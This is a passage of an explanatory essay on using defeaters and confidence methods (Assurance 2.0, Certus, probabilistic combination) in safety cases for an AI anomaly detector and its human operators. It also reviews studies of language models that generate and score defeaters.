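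This flexibility can be useful. If operators dismiss 6 per cent of true detections, experts using GSN can see that the joint miss rate is still acceptable and leave the top claim standing. In Assurance 2.0, the top claim stays unsupported until someone rewrites the response claim. The outcome may be the same, but Assurance 2.0 forces the team to write down why 6 per cent is tolerable. With GSN, experts who already believe that the system is safe could accept the 6 per cent without recording a reason, and the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case already believed that the aircraft was safe.

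Assurance 2.0 also relies on people to judge whether a defeater is relevant, whether the evidence is good enough and whether a residual risk is tolerable. A team determined to finish on time could label an awkward doubt "negligible", and the software would close the case.

### Low, moderate and high confidence

Evidence about operators usually arrives slowly, so a dismissal node may be partly addressed but not refuted for months. For this situation, Diemert and colleagues propose a pattern that places all the evidence the team expects to use beneath the defeater, with items that do not exist yet marked "UNA". Inference rules then assign each combination of evidence a level of confidence that the doubt is resolved (unknown, low, moderate or high), and the team has to explain each rating.

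They apply the pattern to an air traffic control system that Raytheon Canada built for Nav Canada, the country's air navigation service. Controllers give each aircraft a code, and if two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, the display could show one aircraft's altitude beside the other. One defeater is that an aircraft may arrive with a code already in use. The answer is that the software detects the duplicate and someone resolves it in time.

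Part of the evidence for detection comes from simulations, which may not cover enough situations. Their scripts come from real operations, but the analysis of whether they cover the known hazards is not yet available. Under the rule, confidence that the simulations are broad enough is therefore low, which limits confidence in every step above. Controllers and pilots normally resolve duplicate codes, but no argument supports the claim that someone does so in time, so the defeater would not be fully answered even with perfect evidence about the software.

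An invented version for the dismissal node might have these three rules.

| Evidence available | Confidence that operators dismiss no more than 5 per cent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three months of alert logs: 1 of 40 true detections dismissed | Low | The sample is small, and operators may have misjudged some alerts. |
| The logs and a simulator trial: 4 of 234 dismissed | Moderate | The answers are known, but operators knew they were in a trial. |
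| The logs, the trial and six months of planted alerts: 5 of 260 dismissed | High | Operators did about as well at work as in the trial. |

At first only the logs exist, so the argument also serves as a plan for collecting the rest of the evidence. The project could match its precautions to the confidence rating, for instance by having a second operator check every cleared alert until confidence is high. In Assurance 2.0, the defeater would stay open during the earlier stages unless the team accepted the remaining doubt.

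The rules should depend on results as well as on which evidence exists. If operators dismissed 20 of the 260 planted alerts, the team would have more evidence but should have less confidence. Diemert and colleagues allow for such counter-evidence through an additional rule, but they do not specify how much residual doubt can remain at a given rating.

### Belief in words

In his 2026 dissertation, Diemert presents Certus, a method that addresses the unsolved problem of how to combine such ratings. An assessor expresses belief in a phrase such as "I have very high belief that this claim is true", and a small formal language specifies how beliefs combine up the argument. Certus represents the phrases as fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree, so "high" need not end at an exact number. Some practitioners Diemert had interviewed worried that numerical methods lose the nuance of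 an argument. He also asks how a decision-maker without special training should interpret a result such as 88 per cent.

Belief in his account runs from certainty that a claim is false to certainty that it is true, with complete uncertainty in the middle. A credible defeater lowers belief in its target. He distinguishes three views of what happens when someone resolves the defeater:

- **Eliminative:** the work of resolving the doubt adds to belief in the claim, even if the claim has no other support.
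- **Deductive:** belief recovers only what the defeater took away.
- **Strict:** any unresolved defeater defeats the claim completely, however weak the doubt.

Certus has ready-made operators for each view, and authors can choose different ones for different parts of an argument. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether answering a defeater should restore confidence or increase it. For exploratory defeaters about people, the deductive view is safer. A trial may show that earlier false alerts do not lead human operators to dismiss later ones, but this is not evidence that they hear or understand the alerts. Under the eliminative view, a team could become confident in its human operators by refuting a few easy doubts, without measuring how those operators respond.

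Diemert also requires that a residual defeater can keep a degree of belief that affects the claims above it. If a team accepts some risk of dismissal, belief in the top claim can be lower than if the team had refuted the doubt. A degree of belief is more informative than the value "false", but someone still has to decide how much belief is enough.

### Belief in numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities only after reviewers have judged the argument sound and settled its defeaters. In their method, confidence is an assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true. The formula for combining confidence depends on how the supporting claims relate to each other.

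If two kinds of evidence support the same claim independently, the assessor multiplies the doubts. Suppose the assessor has 80 per cent confidence in the response claim based on the simulator trial, and 70 per cent based on the planted alerts. The doubts are 20 and 30 per cent, their product is 6 per cent, and the combined confidence is 94 per cent. But if operators could recognise the test anomalies in both, the two results share a weakness, so they are not independent. When evidence overlaps heavily, Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious alternative is to use only the higher figure, which here is 80 per cent.

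If the claims concern separate situations, such as day and night shifts, the assessor averages the confidences, weighting each by its situation's share of the risk. If each claim depends on the one before, the assessor multiplies the confidences. The benefit of an alert depends on a sequence of this kind, because the AI has to detect the anomaly, the operator has to respond, and the response has to protect the arm. With confidences of 95, 80 and 90 per cent, each assuming that the earlier claims hold, the product is about 68 per cent. A simple average would give 88 per cent and make the argument look much stronger than it is.

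An average can almost completely hide a weak claim about people. If 19 technical claims each have 95 per cent confidence and one claim about operators has 20 per cent, the average is still 91 per cent. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA used similar examples to criticise earlier methods. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would never have judged such a weak claim true, so they would not reach the calculation. The reply is sound as long as reviewers assess the claim about operators candidly before they see the high average.

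Multiplying confidence levels has the opposite drawback, since a long argument needs implausibly high confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment with only seven components needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall. A team is unlikely to justify that much confidence in any claim about how people will behave.

A more useful calculation for the robot arm may be one that includes the cost of being wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby write the overall risk as

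*R* = *P* × *R*(ok) + (1 − *P*) × *R*(not ok)

where *P* is confidence in the argument, *R*(ok) is the risk if the argument is right and *R*(not ok) is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the joint miss rate is 7.25 per cent if operators dismiss 5 per cent of alerts, as the team argues, and 12 per cent if they really dismiss 10 per cent. With 90 per cent confidence, the expected rate is about 7.7 per cent. It stays below the old rate of 10 per cent as long as confidence is above about 42 per cent. Moderate confidence can therefore be enough when a mistake would have limited consequences. If the operators might be dismissing half of all alerts, the same calculation would demand much more.

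### Why an answer expires

All these methods assess the argument as it stands on a particular day. A brake that passed its test in March will probably still work in December if nobody has altered it, but some of the operators who passed a trial in March may have left by then, and the rest will have worked with the AI for nine more months.

Four kinds of change can make an old answer unreliable:

- **Staff:** new operators may never have worked without the AI, and may not have seen it miss anything.
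- **Workload:** each operator may have more telemetry to watch.
- **Software:** a new model or alert threshold changes the share of alerts that are true, and a new display changes how operators check them.
- **Trust:** a long run without a known miss can encourage over-reliance, and a bad week of false alarms can encourage dismissal.

A project usually has records of its staff, workload and software, such as a staff list or a release note, but trust can change without any record, even when those three stay the same.

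*An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) assumes that some assumptions behind a system will become invalid during operation, and that mistaken assumptions about how people interact with the system often lead to breakdowns. Assessors use the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram to examine how design features help people anticipate what will happen and stay in control in various scenarios. They then use the results to identify claims about human interaction and document the context in which the assumptions hold.

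Assessors can repeat the process synchronously, updating the evidence in the safety case alongside the system's life cycle, or asynchronously, watching for signals that the case needs revision. For the robot arm, the team could schedule a synchronous review before each software release and every year. Operators' habits could still change unnoticed for up to a year, so the team also needs to watch for signals between reviews.

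How the team closes a defeater affects whether anyone will notice when the answer goes out of date. If the team refuted the doubt with a trial, the trial stays in the argument, and withdrawing it as out of date leaves both the defeater and the top claim unsupported. A defeater marked "addressed" is only a comment, so if a later update undoes the improved display, no value in the argument changes. A residual doubt has nothing beneath it to withdraw, so it stays false until someone remembers to question it. For doubts about people, the team should therefore prefer a refutation with current evidence to the "addressed" mark, and give every residual doubt a review date.

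### Signals that should reopen a node

Certus can make belief in a claim depend on an indicator, a live measurement with a limit. Belief that operators respond to alerts could be "very high" while false alarms stay within the range the trial covered, and "low" otherwise. In Assurance 2.0, the team could treat a breach of the limit as a reason to reopen the defeater. The indicators below are examples, and each project would have to derive its limits from its own trial.

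| Indicator | Reopen the node if | Node |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per shift | They rise above the range in the trial | Dismissal |
| False alarms per shift | They fall well below that range | Over-reliance |
| Time taken to open the telemetry after an alert | The median rises by half | Dismissal |
| Manual review completed when the AI is silent | Operators skip more than they did in the trial | Over-reliance |
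| Planted alerts dismissed in six months | Operators dismiss 10 or more of 260 | Dismissal |
| Telemetry per operator | It rises by a quarter | Both |
| Operators who joined after the trial | They make up more than a third of the group | Both |
| AI model, alert threshold or display | Anyone changes it | Both |

False alarms appear twice because a fall can encourage over-reliance, just as a rise can encourage dismissal.

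The limit of 10 dismissed planted alerts in half a year is a compromise between missed problems and needless investigations. Ten operators who each receive one planted alert a week receive 260 in total over that period. If they dismiss 2 per cent, as in a good trial, there is about a 4 per cent chance that they dismiss 10 or more and the team reopens the node needlessly. If the rate has risen to 5 per cent, the chance of reaching the limit is about 84 per cent. A lower limit would catch more real problems but cause more false alarms about the operators, which managers could learn to ignore.

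Half a year is a long time to wait for a warning, and response times may give an earlier one. In the student experiment by Dixon and colleagues, response times showed the effect of false alarms more clearly than acceptance did. Slower responses may only mean more careful checking, but they justify looking at the node again before the count of planted alerts reaches its limit.

Once an indicator has reopened a node, someone has to decide whether the arm can keep moving while the team investigates. Diemert wants a confidence method to support this decision by showing whether there is still enough confidence to continue operating. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the top claim is unsupported as soon as the defeater reopens, but the system may be no more dangerous than before. Switching the AI off could also be unsafe, because operators may be out of practice working without it.

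The team should therefore choose a fallback for each node before the system enters service. If the dismissal node reopens, a second operator could check every alert before anyone clears it. If the over-reliance node reopens, a second operator could review the telemetry without seeing the AI's results. Each fallback also needs evidence that it works, preferably from the same trial.

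## Does writing doubts into the argument make safety cases better?

Writing, testing and reopening defeaters takes a lot of work, which a project can justify only if its safety case improves. It might improve in three ways. The search for doubts might reveal flaws that an ordinary review would miss. The finished nodes might record why a team settled each doubt, for people who change the system later. Open doubts might also show engineers what to test or redesign next.

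Practitioners' reports give some support to the claim that defeaters reveal flaws. The evidence for the other two benefits is thinner, and nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of safety cases with and without defeaters.

### What practitioners report

Diemert interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, mostly for cars, aircraft, defence systems or railways. They had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. All 19 had used peer review to judge how much confidence a case deserved, 12 had used defeaters and 9 had used checklists. Only 5 had used the notation of eliminative argumentation, so at least 7 of the 12 expressed their defeaters in some other way.

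These figures don't show how common defeaters are in industry. Diemert recruited participants from his own professional contacts, who are probably more likely than most to have tried defeaters. He works for Critical Systems Labs, which helped MDA with its safety case and sells a software tool for building such arguments.

The participants who had used defeaters generally thought them valuable. One recalled that when their organisation first tried the technique, it found "something like 25 problems that we had not seen previously". This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how serious the problems were. A second ordinary review might also have found them, since any fresh look at an old safety case is likely to reveal problems.

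BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating-system software for cars and other safety-critical products, is similarly enthusiastic about its own practice. It encourages engineers to record all their doubts about a system's safety and then try to eliminate them. In its view, this puts confirmation bias to good use, because an engineer who has to argue that the system is unsafe will look for evidence that it is.

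Diemert's participants also described three difficulties. They did not always know when to stop looking for defeaters. They found it hard to decide whether to word a point as a defeater or as a positive claim. They disagreed about what to do with resolved defeaters. Some thought a visible record of the problem and its solution increased confidence, while others said it invited undue criticism from readers who did not know the technique.

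When Diemert asked what prevents people from assessing confidence in a case by any method, 13 of the 19 mentioned the extra work and 12 the lack of guidance. Ten had trouble interpreting the results, mainly those from numerical methods. Seven mentioned safety culture, since an assessment may reveal problems that somebody then has to fix.

### Better than what?

The benefit of recording doubts would appear years later, when a new team changes the system. Gohar and colleagues argue in their paper on Defeater Cards that a rejected doubt can be as informative to an auditor as an accepted one. This is reasonable, but nobody has tested whether such records help the people who inherit a case. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same safety case, with the resolved defeaters included for only one group, and tell both that the detector's alert threshold has changed. They could count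 how many outdated answers each group finds.

Diemert and colleagues observe that people building a safety case often have to ask what evidence it needs. An open defeater shows them specifically what to look for. The MDA team credited defeaters with guiding its evaluation, for example towards the false-alarm rate, but engineers routinely measure false alarms, so the team might well have measured them anyway.

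The published work on the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, comes closest to a comparison of methods. In *A Discussion and Evaluation of the use of Eliminative Argumentation*, Rees considers the technique alongside other leading ways of assessing hazards and risks for the accelerator's protection system. But when methods are compared on only one system, it is hard to separate the merits of a method from the skill of the people using it.

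In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) ask what a search for defeaters adds to ordinary safety analysis. They point out that some published defeaters are failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which safety engineers would look for anyway. They also suggest that a checklist of common defeaters might be an alternative to generating them with a language model. A checklist would also be a reasonable alternative to an open-ended search, since about half of Diemert's participants already use checklists.

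Defeaters probably add most when the doubt is about evidence. A competent hazard analysis could reveal that operators may dismiss a correct alert, but it would be less likely to reveal that the trial testing their responses included too few false alarms.

A fair experiment would give three groups of reviewers the same safety case, with flaws planted in it, and the same amount of time. One group would review it as usual, another would use a checklist and a third would write defeaters. The researchers would count the flaws each group found and the groundless doubts it raised. Some of the planted flaws would have to concern operators, since a method that is good at finding software faults may be poor at finding mistaken assumptions about people.

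### How much of the published material concerns people?

The 2025 taxonomy by Gohar and colleagues shows how little material there is to learn from. They searched for papers published between 2004 and 2024 and often found partial safety cases that did not mention defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including some that their own team had written for small drones. They do not report how many defeaters these contained or how many fell into each category, so the taxonomy cannot be used to estimate what share of real doubts concern people.

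Human failures are a small part of the scheme. Its tables list 38 types of defeater within the seven categories. Eighteen are logical fallacies, such as arguing in a circle, and only one is human error. That type does not distinguish over-reliance from dismissal, although the two need different evidence. Another human failure appears under "data drift", where the example is a wind change that the pilot does not detect.

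These numbers show how the researchers divided the subject, not how often each problem occurs. They still matter because Gohar and colleagues intend the taxonomy to be used as a checklist, and it would remind a team to think about operators but give little help with what to ask. Its remedies for contextual defeaters include "adequate training", which on its own would be a weak answer to a doubt about over-reliance. Gohar and colleagues also warn that fixed categories may limit analysts' creativity when they face a new kind of problem.

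### Language models as finders of defeaters

Finding defeaters takes time and imagination, so researchers have tried giving the task to language models. *CoDefeater* (2024), an early attempt by the group that later produced the taxonomy, tested GPT-3.5 on two arguments for which people had already written defeaters. One argument concerned the collider's protection system and the other a drone's battery. In the collider test, people rated each result as a complete match, a partial match or no match, and Graydon and Lehman report that the model completely identified more than half of the defeaters.

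GPT-3.5 did worse when a doubt depended on an unstated assumption in the argument. This could be a serious weakness for human-factor defeaters, because a safety case may omit the assumption that operators will read an alert before clearing it. But GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its failures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Matching an existing list is also a poor test of usefulness, because a model that repeats what the team already knows adds nothing. Graydon and Lehman note that the examples in such tests came from papers older than the models, so the training data may have included them.

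In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for the collider's protection system and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. Reviewers scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it explained what the flaw was, where it lay in the argument and why it mattered. The cases' developers confirmed that 25 per cent of the defeaters were reasonable doubts or real errors.

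In a talk on the same project, Viger (2025) reported that about 52 per cent of the defeaters gave concrete information on all three points and about 5 per cent were beyond repair. Eight practitioners also tried the tool while building assurance cases and added about 32 per cent of its suggestions. Roughly 30 per cent of the defeaters in that study came only from the model, and 23 per cent came only from people. The practitioners thought the tool was especially useful as a check after their own first attempt.

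Viger argues that a mistaken suggestion is fairly harmless because it creates false doubt, not false confidence. This is true of a single suggestion, but an engineer who reads hundreds of them is in much the same position as an operator watching a detector. If only a quarter are worth pursuing, the engineer may start to dismiss good ones. If the model is usually thorough, the engineer may stop looking for doubts it has missed. Graydon and Lehman say that automation may tempt people to cut their own thinking short, and that nobody knows how well people supervise this kind of output. Making a first attempt without the model should reduce over-reliance, but it would not stop engineers from dismissing good suggestions.

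### Do experts agree on what is useful?

Researchers have judged generated defeaters by their informativeness, usefulness, coherence and reasonability, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). All four depend on somebody's opinion. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined how far two reviewers agreed about the defeaters from Viger and colleagues' project. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

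Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| What the reviewers scored | Cruise control | Collider protection |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The two reviewers gave the same score for why a cruise-control defeater mattered in 42 of 75 cases (56 per cent), when chance alone would have produced about 57 per cent. Kappa is a rather harsh measure here because both reviewers gave most defeaters full marks, which makes chance agreement high, but a defeater's score still depended heavily on who read it.

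Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring, mainly using defeaters on which the reviewers had agreed, and tested it on those that had caused disagreement. They report an average F1 score of 0.84 when comparing the program with both reviewers together (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). The same version scored between 0.43 and 0.69 against either reviewer alone.

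The program also gave full marks for "why it matters" to 86 of the 92 defeaters in the test, whereas each reviewer gave full marks to 56. Giving nearly every defeater the top score is consistent, but it does not help an engineer decide which doubts to investigate.

None of these studies reports separately on doubts about human factors. The cruise control example could have tested these doubts, because a driver may rely on the system too much. A better test would take an unpublished safety case for a detector and its operators, remove the defeaters about operators over-relying on the detector or dismissing its output, and check whether a current model proposes them.

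Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, six of which proposed using the models to generate defeaters. Only eight of the 14 described any study of whether the proposal worked, and they concluded that none had shown that it did. Their low opinion of the models quickly became outdated, but their criticism of the studies still applies. Comparing a model's output with a list, or with a reviewer's score, does not show that engineers who use the model produce a safer system than engineers who don't.

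### Objections to the method

**The argument may become unreadable.** *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, gives an example for the collider's protection system that has about 500 nodes. Every defeater needs an answer, and every answer needs evidence, so two defeaters for each of 100 claims would add 600 nodes. Gohar and colleagues warn that a diagram quickly becomes unwieldy if it has to hold all the details, which is one reason they put the details on separate cards.

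Software can also hide resolved branches, though residual doubts should stay visible. Deleting the resolved branches would make the diagram smaller still, but the team would lose the connection that reopens a doubt when its evidence goes out of date.

**The list of doubts may be incomplete.** *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* concedes that eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will find all the relevant defeaters. A critic could say that the method only replaces the question "is the system safe?" with "have we thought of every doubt?" An ordinary safety case can overlook the same doubts, but a written list at least lets outsiders see which ones the team considered and add others.

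A team can also estimate how many doubts it has missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two groups search separately. One finds 20 doubts, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's doubts, so its 15 are probably about half of a total of 30. Together the groups have found 25, leaving about 5. The team can use this estimate as a rough guide to when to stop searching. But the estimate is too low if both groups tend to overlook the same doubts, just as a detector and its operators can miss the same difficult anomalies.

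For the robot arm, a more direct reply is that a trial measuring the joint miss rate includes the effect of every reason why operators fail under the trial's conditions, even reasons nobody has listed. If operators dismissed alerts because the display used a confusing colour, for example, the result would include the missed anomalies even if it did not reveal the cause. The list of defeaters is then needed only to explain a bad result and to identify conditions that the trial did not cover.

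**A team may choose easy doubts.** Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for leaving out, misclassifying or selecting defeaters to make a case look robust. A team could refute 20 doubts about the wording of its training manual, never mention dismissal, and report that it had resolved all 20 defeaters, a perfect score on the tally used in eliminative argumentation.

Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, automatic searches of logs and past failures, and third-party assessment. Third-party assessment is probably the most useful for doubts about people, provided the assessors can add their own defeaters and talk to operators without their managers present. Operators know which alerts they ignore, but they have little reason to tell the team whose detector they would be criticising.

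**Reviewers have biases too.** Bloomfield and colleagues recommend defeaters partly because human judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. But people also decide which doubts to raise and whether an answer is good enough. One of Diemert's participants said their organisation relied on peer review "Probably more … than I'm comfortable with". If the engineer who designed an alert display also judges the trial of that display, recording the doubt as a defeater will not make the judgement impartial.

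Agreement was low among Rohlinger and colleagues' reviewers, so two people could judge each important answer separately before they discuss it, and the team could record any disagreement alongside the defeater. For a trial of operators' responses, one of the two should be a human-factors specialist and the other should have worked at the display. If they disagree about whether the planted anomalies were realistic, the defeater should stay open while the team runs a further test or changes the anomalies.
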